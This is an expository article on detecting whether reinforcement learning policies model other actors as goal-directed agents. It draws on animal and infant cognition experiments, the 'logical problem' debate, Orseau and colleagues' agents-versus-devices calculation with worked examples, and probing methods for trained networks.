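# Detecting whether reinforcement learning policies model other actors as goal-directed agents

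## What it means to model another actor as an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes to collect more of it. Many programs trained this way share their surroundings with other actors, and they do better when they can predict what those actors will do. A driver predicts where a rolling ball will be from its speed, but predicts where a pedestrian will be partly from where the pedestrian is trying to go. Psychologists have spent decades on experiments that separate these kinds of prediction in infants and animals, and the same experiments can be adapted to trained networks.

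A small example is a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells on which things move one cell at a time. A corridor nine cells long runs from west to east. The trained program steers a blue disc, which sits in the seventh cell and earns a small reward for every step it stays there. A red triangle enters at the west end and moves east, one cell per step. North of the corridor is a room whose only door opens off the ninth cell. A green square lies in the room, level with the fifth cell. Red triangles collect green squares. When the triangle reaches the fourth cell, the disc moves into an alcove and lets it pass.

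At least three mechanisms would produce this. A *motion model* predicts an actor's position by extrapolating its movement. The triangle has moved east three times in a row, so the model predicts that it will be in the seventh cell three steps from now. A *behaviour rule* is a learned link from visible cues to what an actor does next, or directly to the policy's own payoff. In training, staying put when a red triangle was three cells away and pointing at the disc usually led to a collision that reduced the payoff, and the rule needs to contain only that association. A *goal model* predicts what an actor will do from an outcome it pursues and the means available to it. The triangle is trying to reach the green square, and its only route, via the ninth cell, passes through the disc.

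The disc steps aside under each of these explanations, so we have to change the scene to distinguish them. If we put the green square in the fifth cell of the corridor, the triangle will stop short of the disc. A program with a goal model should then leave the disc where it is and go on collecting reward, while one with a motion model or the simple rule should still move it aside. We can also leave the square in the room and remove the piece of wall beside the fifth cell, which gives the triangle a shorter way in. Again, only a program with a goal model should keep the disc in place. To distinguish the motion model from the rule, we can send a grey crate down the corridor at the triangle's speed. A program with a motion model should move the disc aside for the crate, but one with a rule about red triangles should not.

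But if training included thousands of corridors with the square in the fifth cell, a longer rule ("red triangle three cells off, pointing this way, no green square in between") would also keep the disc in place. The changed scene therefore has to be a *held-out test*, a situation kept out of training, so that the policy cannot succeed because of past reward in that situation. Much of the dispute below is about whether a held-out test is enough.

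### Inside the trained program

*Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues) describes a *policy* as a mapping from a learner's current input, possibly together with some internal state, to an action. In the corridor, the policy is a neural network trained to maximise a number, the *reward*, over time. The paper also distinguishes model-free methods, which improve a policy without an explicit model of how the world responds, from model-based methods, which use a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.

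The labels "model-free" and "model-based" describe the training method, so a model-free policy doesn't have to run on behaviour rules. Its network can develop any internal quantity that raises reward, which could include an estimate of where the triangle is heading. A model-based system, meanwhile, might predict the next few video frames and represent the triangle only as moving pixels.

The network usually gets only a limited view of the grid, perhaps the few cells in front of the disc, and has to keep the rest in memory. This is called *partial observation*. The other actor, the triangle, often has a limited view too, so what it has seen can matter.

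For every input, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*. Suppose the grid holds a green square in the room and a yellow one in the fifth cell, and that some triangles collect green and others yellow. Researchers can train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to identify which colour the present triangle is trying to collect. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers need an *intervention*. They change the activations from the pattern for "green" to the pattern for "yellow", keep the picture the same, and check whether the disc now stays put.

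Engineers sometimes build a goal model into a policy. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a network trained on labels from the cooking game Overcooked to output the probability of each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion. The open question is whether ordinary policies, which get reward for results but no intention labels, also learn to model goals.

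### Alive, goal-directed, seeing, believing

In the reinforcement-learning literature, "agent" means any learner that acts, but psychologists use the word more narrowly. Leslie's *A Theory of Agency* sorts the properties that distinguish agents from other objects into three classes. Mechanically, agents have an internal and renewable source of energy, so they can start moving without a push. Their actional properties are pursuing goals and reacting to surroundings they perceive. Their cognitive properties are attitudes to information, such as holding something to be true. Leslie hypothesizes that people have a separate mechanism for processing each class, and that each mechanism feeds the next.

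Goals need a level of their own because the same motion can serve different goals. Someone hammering a nail may be building a house or a boat, and the hammering looks the same. The goal lies in the future and may never come about, so no description of the movement contains it. Beliefs also need to be modeled, because they can explain actions even when they are false. In Leslie's example, John jumps into a shop doorway to get out of the rain when it isn't raining. The rain that explains his jump doesn't exist, so a learner that only correlates circumstances with outcomes has nothing to correlate with the jump.

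Leslie's account of agency does not require being alive. Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2026) follow him in *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, saying that most agents are animate but that animacy is not part of what makes them agents. They add that people do not treat an unfamiliar object as an agent if it moves by itself but wanders at random, without aiming at or responding to anything.

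In the corridor, a policy that reacts to the triangle because it has a face, or because it started moving without a push, is reacting to *animacy*, the appearance of being alive. *Agency attribution* means treating the triangle, unlike the crate, as something that has goals and responds to what it perceives. Goal attribution means identifying which goal the triangle has, green or yellow. Attribution of perception means representing whether the triangle can see the square from where it stands. A policy that attributes belief would predict that the triangle walks to the square's old, empty spot if the square moved while the triangle was looking away. A goal model requires goal attribution but doesn't require attribution of perception or belief, so a policy that fails a false-belief test may still have a goal model.

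Experiments at any of these levels depend on a *matched control*, a condition identical to the test except for the feature under study. Leslie and Keeble used one with six-month-old infants. Some infants watched a film in which one object hit another and the second moved off at once. Others saw the same film with a short pause after the impact, which for adults destroys the impression of pushing. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters showed each group its film backwards. The reversal changed the direction and order of movement equally in both films, but it swapped the pusher and the pushed only in the film without a pause. The infants who had watched that film regained more interest, so they had registered something beyond positions and timings.

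### The logical problem

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argued that the usual experiments could not show, even in principle, whether chimpanzees understand seeing and knowing. In one of their examples, a low-ranking chimpanzee watches while a dominant rival, Joe, sees an experimenter hide food. Then the door opens and a different dominant, Mary, comes out. If the subordinate is bolder with Mary than it would be with Joe, it may have reasoned that Mary did not see the food being hidden and so does not know where it is. Or it may have applied the rule that rivals who were present and facing the food tend to go for it, while absent rivals tend not to.

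Critics and defenders call this the "logical problem". Halina (2015), one of its opponents, lays out the reasoning behind it in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*. Here, *s* is an observable situation, *cs* is the other animal's cognitive state and *b* is its behaviour.

1. No animal perceives *cs* directly. An animal that uses *cs* has to infer it from *s*, so it must know that *s* leads to *cs*.
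2. The inference is useful only if it ends in a prediction, so the animal must also know that *cs* leads to *b*.
3. An animal that knows *s* → *cs* → *b* thereby also knows *s* → *b*.
4. The link *s* → *b* on its own gives the same prediction, and so the same choice in the experiment.
5. Success in the experiment is therefore no evidence that the animal represents *cs*.

Sceptics such as Povinelli and Vonk accept that chimpanzees form abstract categories of behaviour, such as a "threat display" that covers many different instances of bristling hair and pursed lips, and predict what follows from one, so they are not behaviourists. They argue that also crediting chimpanzees with beliefs about mental states adds nothing to this explanation. *Snipping or Editing?* discusses the philosopher Elliott Sober's formulation of the dispute as two causal chains. In one, the dominant chimpanzee's behaviour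 leads the subordinate to form beliefs about that behaviour, which lead it to act. The other has an extra link, the subordinate's beliefs about the dominant's mind, which the sceptic removes. More controls do not help, and Povinelli and Vonk write that "control will chase control with no end in sight", because each new condition must differ visibly from the last, and the subordinate could be following a rule based on that difference.

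It is very hard to design an experiment that avoids this objection. Buckner's *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* examines an ingenious attempt by the philosopher Robert Lurz. A subordinate chimpanzee learns that dominants take yellow bananas and ignore orange fakes. It learns separately, with other objects, that a red transparent screen makes yellow things look orange. In the test, the dominant sees a real yellow banana through the red screen. Lurz thought that only an animal that could work out how the banana *looks* to the dominant would expect the dominant to leave it alone. Buckner found a rule that produces the same expectation without working this out: yellow things behind red screens have the same behavioural consequences as orange things in the open.

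Povinelli and Vonk proposed an experiment in which a chimpanzee tries on two buckets, a red one that it can't see through and a blue one that it can. It then sees people wearing the buckets for the first time and can beg from either. Because the colours are arbitrary and the chimpanzee has never watched anyone behave while wearing such a bucket, a preference for the person in blue would have to draw on its own experience of seeing. In *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, Andrews replies that this experiment is open to the same criticism that prompted it, and suggests giving animals a chance to look for explanations of odd behaviour rather than asking them to predict behaviour, as other tests do. Penn and Povinelli later turned to a feeding contest with many randomly mixed conditions, meant to keep animals from succeeding by following any single simple rule.

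### Replies to it

Halina replies that the argument proves too much. The philosopher Carl Hempel had noticed that when a scientific theory uses an unobservable to connect two observations, it can always be rewritten to link them directly. Few scientists give up unobservables for that reason. An animal that reads minds also uses an unobservable, another's mental state, to connect observations, so a matching behaviour rule will exist for every success it could have. The existence of the rule is therefore no evidence that the animal uses it.

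Halina argues that a collection of experiments can count as evidence that chimpanzees represent what others see. Chimpanzees treat a rival as not seeing the food when its eyes are closed, when its head is turned, and when an opaque barrier stands in the way. These cases share no single visible cue, but in all of them the rival can't see the food. A sceptic who explains the behaviour by rules about visible cues has to add a rule for each new situation, and can name the rule only after seeing the result. Lurz objects that the cases do share a cue, the lack of an unobstructed line of gaze. Halina points to an experiment by Melis and colleagues in which chimpanzees had to reason about what a competitor *could* see when they couldn't observe it looking. Buckner doubts that "line of gaze" is a single cue, since an animal has to assemble it from body posture, eye direction and the positions of barriers.

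Buckner thinks the problem lies in the word "represent". People recognise cows by shape, mooing and smell, so a horse disguised as a cow, with a hidden loudspeaker and some manure, would fool them. Nobody concludes from this that people only have a concept of how cows look and sound, rather than a concept of cows. On the view Buckner adapts from the philosopher Fred Dretske, the concept is about cows because learning moves people towards cues that pick out cows, as when they discover the trick and revise the cues they rely on. An animal would likewise show that it represents seeing if it could learn new signs of what others see, combine them with old ones in new situations, and stop using a sign that had started to mislead it.

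The rule "red triangles take the shortest open path to the nearest green square" is a narrow goal model by the definition above, because it includes an outcome and the means open to the actor. A sceptic who uses this rule to explain the disc's behaviour in every altered corridor is therefore attributing a goal model to the disc, even if they call it a behaviour rule. The substantive disagreement is about rules that leave out the outcome, or include it only for layouts the learner has met before, and those rules fail in new layouts.

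So Halina seems right that the logical problem gives no reason to throw out the evidence from animals. A more modest version of the problem remains, because success is very weak evidence when the learner could already have met the same situation and been rewarded in it. Better evidence comes from transfer to situations where the learner has not yet had a chance to learn the answer from reward. Shanahan and colleagues give an example from physical reasoning. Rooks learned to get food out of a transparent tube by pulling a stick in the direction that avoided a trap. Experimenters then gave them tubes with the same working parts in a different arrangement. Some birds succeeded within a few trials, which a bird that had learned only surface associations should not have managed.

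### What changes when the subject is a network

The behaviour-rule hypothesis does make predictions of its own about a network, despite Halina's complaint that it makes none. The structures *s* → *b* and *s* → *cs* → *b* differ causally, so researchers can look inside the network for the middle term, *cs*. If the policy has a goal model, moving the square, swapping a green-collecting triangle for a yellow-collecting one, or letting the triangle double back towards a new target should all change the same internal variable, and intervening on that variable should change what the disc does. If the policy has separate rules instead, researchers should find no shared variable, or one they can alter without changing what the disc does.

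*Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) points out that experimenters can know a machine's perceptions exactly and study its training in depth, which nobody can do for a chimpanzee with decades of unrecorded social life. Experimenters can also freeze the network's weights before the test. The rooks kept learning during their few trials, but a frozen policy can draw only on its training and whatever it holds in memory during the episode.

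A reinforcement learning policy can meet every variation of a simple task many times in training. If the triangle can start in any of nine cells, the square can lie in any of twenty places, and the wall can have a gap in one of nine positions or none, there are 1,800 possible corridors. A million training episodes would show the network each corridor more than 500 times on average, and a network with enough capacity could store a separate response to every one. Halina's argument from variety assumes that the animal has not already met all the variety. No chimpanzee has had training like this, but in a small gridworld the assumption is false unless the experimenter withholds whole families of layouts. Policies also find cues that no one intended. Shanahan and colleagues note that policies can and often do master complex three-dimensional tasks through correlations between pixels, without treating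 objects as objects.

Looking inside the network doesn't solve Buckner's problem either. A probe that seems to detect "this triangle is after the green square" may be detecting "this triangle is about to enter the seventh cell", which predicts behaviour without representing a goal. The two nearly always occur together in the corridor, but a second task can separate them by rewarding the disc for reaching the triangle's target first, so that the same goal calls for a different response. If the variable that made the disc step aside in the corridor now makes it race to the right square, it is fair to call that variable "goal". A formula can also quantify, from behaviour alone, whether "agent" or "device" better explains a path.

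### Borrowing from comparative psychology

Psychologists who study animals have both overestimated and underestimated their subjects. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, want AI researchers to learn from both mistakes. Overestimation is the better known. Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s, seemed to do sums by tapping out the answers, but he was following unconscious cues from his owner. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to image-recognition networks that matched people on photographs but failed after changes invisible to the human eye, because they had relied mostly on superficial features such as texture. The same mistake is possible with the corridor. If the wall with a gap in it always has slightly different shading, the disc may be responding to the shading.

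The opposite mistake, taking a failed test as proof that an ability is missing, gets less attention. Early studies concluded that dogs could not keep track of a hidden reward, because they failed when an experimenter carried it out of sight in a container and left it somewhere new. Later work found that the container had distracted them, and other tasks suggest that dogs do keep track of hidden objects. Language models used to fail sums with large numbers partly because of how the software split the digits into chunks, and grouping the digits from the right improved their results considerably. A policy may fail the moved-square test for a similar reason. If stepping into the alcove barely lowers the reward, training never penalised needless caution, and the disc will step aside whatever the network predicts about the triangle. In a fair test, a wrong prediction must lower the reward substantially.

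Existing tools for this sort of work mostly cover the physical world. The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated arena with ramps, tunnels, walls and food-like rewards, built so that researchers can run animal experiments on software. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) lists 900 tasks on spatial reasoning, working memory, counting and tool use, over 12,000 on tracking hidden objects, and over 5,000 on what one can do with an object. It describes the arena's main purpose as testing spatial and physical cognition, which it defines as dealing with a non-social environment. Michelson and colleagues noted in 2021 that the 900-task set included no tests of social reasoning. They reviewed 21 social tasks from work with children and animals and began rebuilding them as gridworlds. Only six of the 21 fall under preferences or intent. Most of the others concern what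 someone sees, knows or falsely believes, or how to deceive them.

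## A calculation that tells agents from devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, devised a way to compute, from an actor's path alone, the probability that the actor is pursuing a goal. They built on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described several strategies, or stances, for predicting the same thing. An observer who takes the *physical stance* uses what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. One who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent and works out what its beliefs and desires would lead it to do.

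Either stance can be applied to anything, but one may give a simpler explanation than the other. Someone could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it wants to follow a parabola, and Newton's laws are simpler. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it's colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally short. For the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, the goal is the much shorter description. The network can play well by reacting to the board, without searching ahead, but a mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is one line. So an "agent" in this calculation is anything whose behavior can be predicted concisely from a goal, whether or not it plans.

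### Two mixtures

Orseau and colleagues tried the idea in a gridworld with walls, four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) and a triangle that moves up, down, left or right. A *device* is a direct mapping from inputs to moves. Theirs reacts to its own last move and to what lies in the next cell in that direction, which can be a wall, nothing, or a balloon of one of the four colours. A rule assigns a move to each of the 24 resulting contexts, so there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, different rules.

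We don't know which rule the triangle might be following, so the calculation averages over many possible rules. A *mixture* is a weighted average of the probabilities that many models give to one path. The device mixture learns each context separately and initially treats every division of probability among the four moves as equally likely. If a context occurs n times in the path and the triangle makes the same move each time, it contributes a factor of 6/((n+1)(n+2)(n+3)), which is 1/4 for one visit and 1/10 for two. The likelihood of the path is the product of these factors.

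An *agent* has one of four goals, to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. For each goal, a planning algorithm finds the best moves from every cell, which are the ones on a shortest route. The agent takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The calculation treats all values of ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely and averages over them. If there is exactly one best move at each of T steps, and the triangle takes it k times, the likelihood of the path under that goal is

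1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k) × 3^(T − k)),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. The agent mixture averages this over the four goals.

The two mixtures start out equally probable, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the triangle is an agent is G/(G + D), where G is the path's likelihood under the agent mixture and D is its likelihood under the device mixture.

### Ten steps by hand

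Suppose the triangle takes ten steps towards the green balloon, making the best move every time, and walls leave only one shortest route. The formula gives 1/11 for the green goal, which has a weight of 1/4, so G is about 1/44. The other goals add almost nothing to G if the path leads away from them. A goal for which all ten moves were wrong would add about 1/2,600,000.

If the run is ten moves straight to the right, the first step has no previous move, so it is its own context and contributes a factor of 1/4. The other nine steps share the context "last move right, nothing ahead" and together contribute 6/(10 × 11 × 12), or 1/220. D is therefore 1/880, and the odds are 20 to 1 in favor of an agent.

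Now put a wall in the way, so that the triangle goes right three times, up three times and right four times. G is still 1/44, because every move is still the best one. The device mixture does much worse:

- The first step again contributes 1/4.
- The turn at the wall is the only visit to "last move right, wall ahead" and contributes another 1/4.
- "Last move right, nothing ahead" comes up five times, always followed by a move right, for 1/56.
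- "Last move up, nothing ahead" comes up three times. The triangle goes up twice and then turns right although nothing blocks it, for 3! × 2! × 1!/6!, or 1/60.

The product is 1/53,760, and the odds are about 1,200 to 1. These figures assume that the tenth step ends next to the balloon. If the tenth step reaches the balloon instead, the device encounters one more new context, "balloon ahead", and the odds rise to 60 to 1 for the straight run and about 3,050 to 1 for the detour.

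The 20 to 1 odds for an agent on the straight run are suspicious, since a ball rolling down the corridor would get the same score. They arise because the device mixture has no preference for continuing in the same direction and has to learn it from scratch. Replacing the mixture with a single motion model, "repeat the last move, with occasional lapses", and averaging over the lapse rate in the same way raises D for the straight run to 1/40, which makes the odds 44 to 40 in favour of the device. For the detour, which breaks this rule twice, D is 1/12,960 and the odds are still about 295 to 1 for an agent. Against a decent motion model, only the detour is evidence for an agent, which is also why experimenters who study infants use detours.

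### The published runs

Orseau and colleagues steered the triangle along six kinds of path. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood, so a lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of 2.3 multiplies the odds by ten.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
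| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Heading for one balloon, then turning to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon still strongly favors an agent, by almost 100,000 to 1, because the balloon is hard to reach and a device would be unlikely to get there. The wall-follower's behavior favors a device, because the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" covers everything it does. However, avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the agent mixture did not include the explanation that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls.

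The verdict for the path that changes target depends even more on what the agent mixture allows. With a fixed goal, the agent's score is 92.14, and the verdict is clearly device. Orseau and colleagues got the score of 30.30 by letting the agent switch goals with probability 1/(t+1) at step t. This reasonable assumption about how long goals last reverses the verdict for the same path.

For the random moves, the posterior probability of a device is 92%, but this means very little. Guessing each move with probability 1/4 would score 138.6, better than either mixture. The calculation only compares its two explanations, even when both predict worse than chance, so any test built on it needs pure chance as a third candidate.

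### From the triangle to the disc

Everything so far classifies the triangle. In the corridor, the triangle could be a five-line script, and the question is whether the disc's network predicts it the way the agent mixture does or the way the device mixture does.

Both mixtures make forecasts that can be compared with the network's. Suppose the triangle has moved right ten times along a corridor that continues ahead, and the only way to its green square is a passage that opens upwards from the cell it has just reached. All ten moves were the best available, so the agent mixture gives "up" a probability of 11/12 and each other move 1/36. The situation "last move right, nothing ahead" has occurred nine times before, always followed by a move right, so the device mixture gives "right" 10/13 and each other move 1/13. If the square lies straight ahead instead, "right" is the most probable move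 under both mixtures, at 11/12 and 10/13, and the trial does little to distinguish them. The informative trials are those where the two forecasts differ substantially, and an experimenter can find them by computing both forecasts for every candidate layout before running any trials.

A linear probe can extract the network's own forecast by predicting the triangle's next move from the disc's activations. Researchers would train the probe on ordinary layouts and apply it unchanged to held-out junctions. It gives a probability, q, for each of the four moves. A natural score is the sum, over the four moves, of q times the logarithm of the ratio of the agent mixture's probability to the device mixture's. At the junction, a disc certain of "up" scores +2.48 and one certain of "right" scores −3.32. With the square straight ahead, a disc certain of "right" scores only +0.18, regardless of why it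 expects that move.

This score can make a network with no expectations look slightly device-like. A network that gives every move 1/4 scores −0.72 at the junction, only because the device mixture's forecast is the flatter one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a remedy in its own measure, which subtracts what chance would achieve. In its example, a mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best forecast based on that goal has an average log probability of −0.50 and a coin toss scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19, against 0.69 for a mouse that never errs. The same subtraction works for the disc. If its forecasts of what the triangle actually does are no better than chance, it isn't modelling the triangle as anything.

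Researchers can also score behaviour without inspecting the network. Suppose the cell beyond the triangle is empty and the disc is one cell further on. The disc earns a reward r for stepping into the empty cell but loses C if the triangle steps in at the same moment, so it should step in only if C times the chance of a collision is less than r. That means C must be below 1.3r under the device forecast, which predicts from the triangle's past moves, and below 36r under the agent forecast, which predicts from its goal. If C is set at 10r, a disc using the agent forecast should step in and one using the device forecast should hold back.

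The test also needs actors that are devices, such as a wall-follower that passes the same junction. A disc that predicts that every moving thing will turn off towards a green square has a goal model but applies it indiscriminately.

### Priors, goal lists and lucky stones

The odds depend on what the experimenter puts in. With a hundred possible goals instead of four, G in the worked example falls to 1/1,100. The straight run then slightly favours a device, and the odds for the detour fall from 1,200 to about 49. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence, because their probability is subjective by design and is meant to reflect the observer's background knowledge. It is less of a problem in a gridworld than in the wild, because the experimenter decides what triangles collect, can repeat the calculation with other lists of goals and other devices, and can drop trials on which the verdict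 changes.

Making the device class as general as possible doesn't help distinguish agents from devices. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that includes every computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of these programs are planners, so the device mixture contains a copy of every agent, with a description longer by at most the length of the planner. This puts a fixed limit on the odds in favour of an agent. As with the sceptic's rule about the shortest open path to the square, the comparison is interesting only if the devices leave out the goal.

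Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *Discovering Agents*. When an actor makes a single two-way choice, any description of its behaviour is already short, so a goal can't shorten it. The calculation also uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it may count a stone that happens to be the right size to block a pipe as an agent that blocks pipes. They define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different consequences, which excludes the stone because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

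The example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. The floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slides the opposite way from the one it chose. Choosing to go right gets it the cheese 70% of the time. If the mouse instead slides the wrong way three times in four, and has learned this, it should choose to go left. The experimenter can also separate what the mouse wants from what is merely useful to it, by making its position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. The mouse should then stop responding to how slippery the floor is.

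This could become a good held-out test for the disc. The triangle would cross a floor that reverses its moves, and the test would check whether the disc predicts that the triangle will aim away from the green square. A rule that links seeing a square to moving towards it would give the wrong prediction.

Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, because it won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects, but that the policy and its training process together are an agent. A triangle steered by a frozen network may therefore not meet their definition, however well it hunts green squares, even though the disc's best way to predict its movements is still from the triangle's goal.

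### Does every system have a goal?

A more radical objection is that no behaviour is specific to agents. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system purely by how it responds to inputs and ask which combinations of goal and believed environment would make those responses optimal. They show that for every deterministic system, there is at least one combination for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. They construct this combination by attributing to the system the belief that any departure from what it actually does, at any step, would end all hope of success. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and see it as a challenge for the approach of Orseau and colleagues. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), goes further and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in this way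 even in principle.

The theorem is correct, but it barely affects a calculation with a short list of goals and a known map, because the trivial goals aren't on the list. No one could have used a trivial goal to predict the triangle's behaviour either, since stating the goal requires knowing the whole behaviour beforehand. Halina's complaint that sceptics can name their behaviour rules only after seeing the result also applies to these goals. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't capture Dennett's point that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others, and they doubt that the trivial attribution would often be fruitful. MacDermott and colleagues suggest excluding it either by defining goals over states of the world, leaving out the system's own actions, or by penalising complicated goals.

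A separate dispute is whether agency is independent of the observer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that it isn't. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to that goal, and they argue that each of these conditions depends on a prior choice by whoever is judging. For example, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can have the goal of doing so, unless somebody first decides what makes a goal meaningful. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

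Their alternative classifies systems by how they process information. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but fixed rules, and Class III systems have rules that change with their own activity. Kagan and colleagues consider this kind of change necessary for agency. The classes are less clear-cut than an objective test would need. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats under Class I but "bang bang" thermostats, which also only switch on and off, under Class II. A network with memory and frozen weights would seem to belong in Class II, so the green-square hunter would not be an agent by this test either.

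Abel and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about the triangle, but the experiment on the disc doesn't depend on whether they are right. Once an experimenter has written down the two mixtures, there is a fact about which one the forecasts of the disc's network resemble. Abel and colleagues also suggest that observers might choose between frames by predictive power, and reward already pushes the disc towards whatever predicts the triangle best.

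Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, also deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, and some of their cases have practical consequences. One is how finely to specify a goal, such as whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese. MacDermott and colleagues met a version of this problem when they widened the goal region in a small gridworld from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for the official goal fell because accidental success had become easier. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because it always went to the nearest goal squares, and so looked like a policy aimed only at those. To test whether the disc expects triangles to seek *any* green square or a particular one, an experimenter can swap the square for another green one. If no possible trial distinguishes two goals, it makes no difference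 to the disc which one it attributes.

In another of their cases, two mice choose at the same time while watching each other. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell, and the other has to reason about its reasoning. The calculation by Orseau and colleagues treats the triangle's surroundings as a known environment, which in the corridor includes the disc. If the triangle dodges the disc, its best moves depend on what it expects the disc to do. The first experiments should therefore use a scripted triangle that ignores the disc.

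Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical of looking inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This is a reason not to expect all networks to share one "goal" pattern, but it isn't evidence against probing the activations of a single network, as a test of the disc would.

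### Recent measurements

There is still no agreed definition to settle these disputes. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, calls for precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" for AI systems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the lowest level of its graded scale as "no goal representation; behavior purely reactive", which combines two properties that AlphaGo's policy network shows are worth distinguishing.

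*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) has a more useful measure, the *intention quotient*. It is the probability that a policy brings about some outcome, minus the lowest probability any available policy could achieve, divided by the gap between the highest and lowest. A policy that reaches the outcome 80% of the time, where the possible range is 10% to 90%, scores 0.875. The same score would mean very little if the range were only 50% to 52%, and the paper warns that there is not enough evidence of intention where actions hardly affect the outcome. The same limit applies when choosing trials for the disc, because a triangle that will drift into the green square whatever it does gives the disc no reason to model goals.

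Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with probes. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate fully visible gridworlds. One variant contained a key but no door to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. An observer fitting goals to those runs might well infer that getting the key was one of the model's goals, although its instructions gave it no use for one.

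They then trained probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. A small nonlinear probe identified about 70% of cells correctly. On grids where it reached 76%, a linear probe reached only 39%, so a linear probe's failure to find information is weak evidence that the information is absent. On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. The disc could similarly attribute the correct goal to the triangle but place the wall in the wrong cell. Its forecasts would then poorly match an agent mixture computed on the true grid but closely match one computed on its own map, so both comparisons are worth making.

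Arghal and colleagues had less success with interventions. In preliminary experiments, they replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model's own position had moved. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once.

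## Expecting an actor to keep its goal and take the short route

Researchers can extract a network's forecast of the triangle's next move as four probabilities. Psychologists can't do this with infants and dogs, so they infer expectations from where the infants or dogs look and for how long.

One method measures *looking time*. An experimenter repeats an event until the infant gets bored, which psychologists call habituation, and then changes something. If infants look longer at one change than at another, the experimenter concludes that the change they looked at longer broke an expectation. In one version, an infant counts as bored when its total looking time over three consecutive trials falls below half of its highest total for any three earlier consecutive trials. If the infant looked for 10, 9 and 11 seconds in the earlier three, the later total must be below 15 seconds.

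The other method measures *anticipatory gaze*, using an eye tracker to record where the infant looks before the actor arrives. In *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012) briefly hid an actor behind a screen. They counted a glance towards where the actor would reappear as a prediction only if the infant made it before the actor had been back in view for 200 milliseconds, since eyes need about that long to react. Anticipatory gaze has to come earlier than the response measured by looking time, which follows a finished action, so the infant has less information to use.

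### A hand, a rod and two toys

Woodward (1998), in *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, showed infants an actor who repeatedly reached for the same one of two toys, for example a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. Once the infants had habituated, Woodward swapped the toys' positions. The actor then either reached left as before and grasped the bear (a new goal on the old path) or reached right and grasped the ball (the old goal on a new path).

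A motion model predicts another reach to the left, so a reach to the right should be more surprising. Nine-month-olds instead looked longer when the actor grasped the new toy. A second group of nine-month-olds, who saw a rod about the size of the actor's arm touch the toy, did not show this pattern. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker response to the hand. In a further study, six-month-olds showed the effect for a hand but not for an inanimate object with moving digits that grasped the toy, so a grasping movement alone was not enough to produce it.

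Daum and colleagues repeated the design with an animated fish that swam to one of two toys. Their 24 nine-month-olds looked for an average of 9.6 seconds when the fish went to the new toy and 7.3 seconds when it took a new path to the old one. Nineteen infants looked longer at the new goal and five did not. This is good evidence about the group, but it isn't enough to tell what any particular infant expected.

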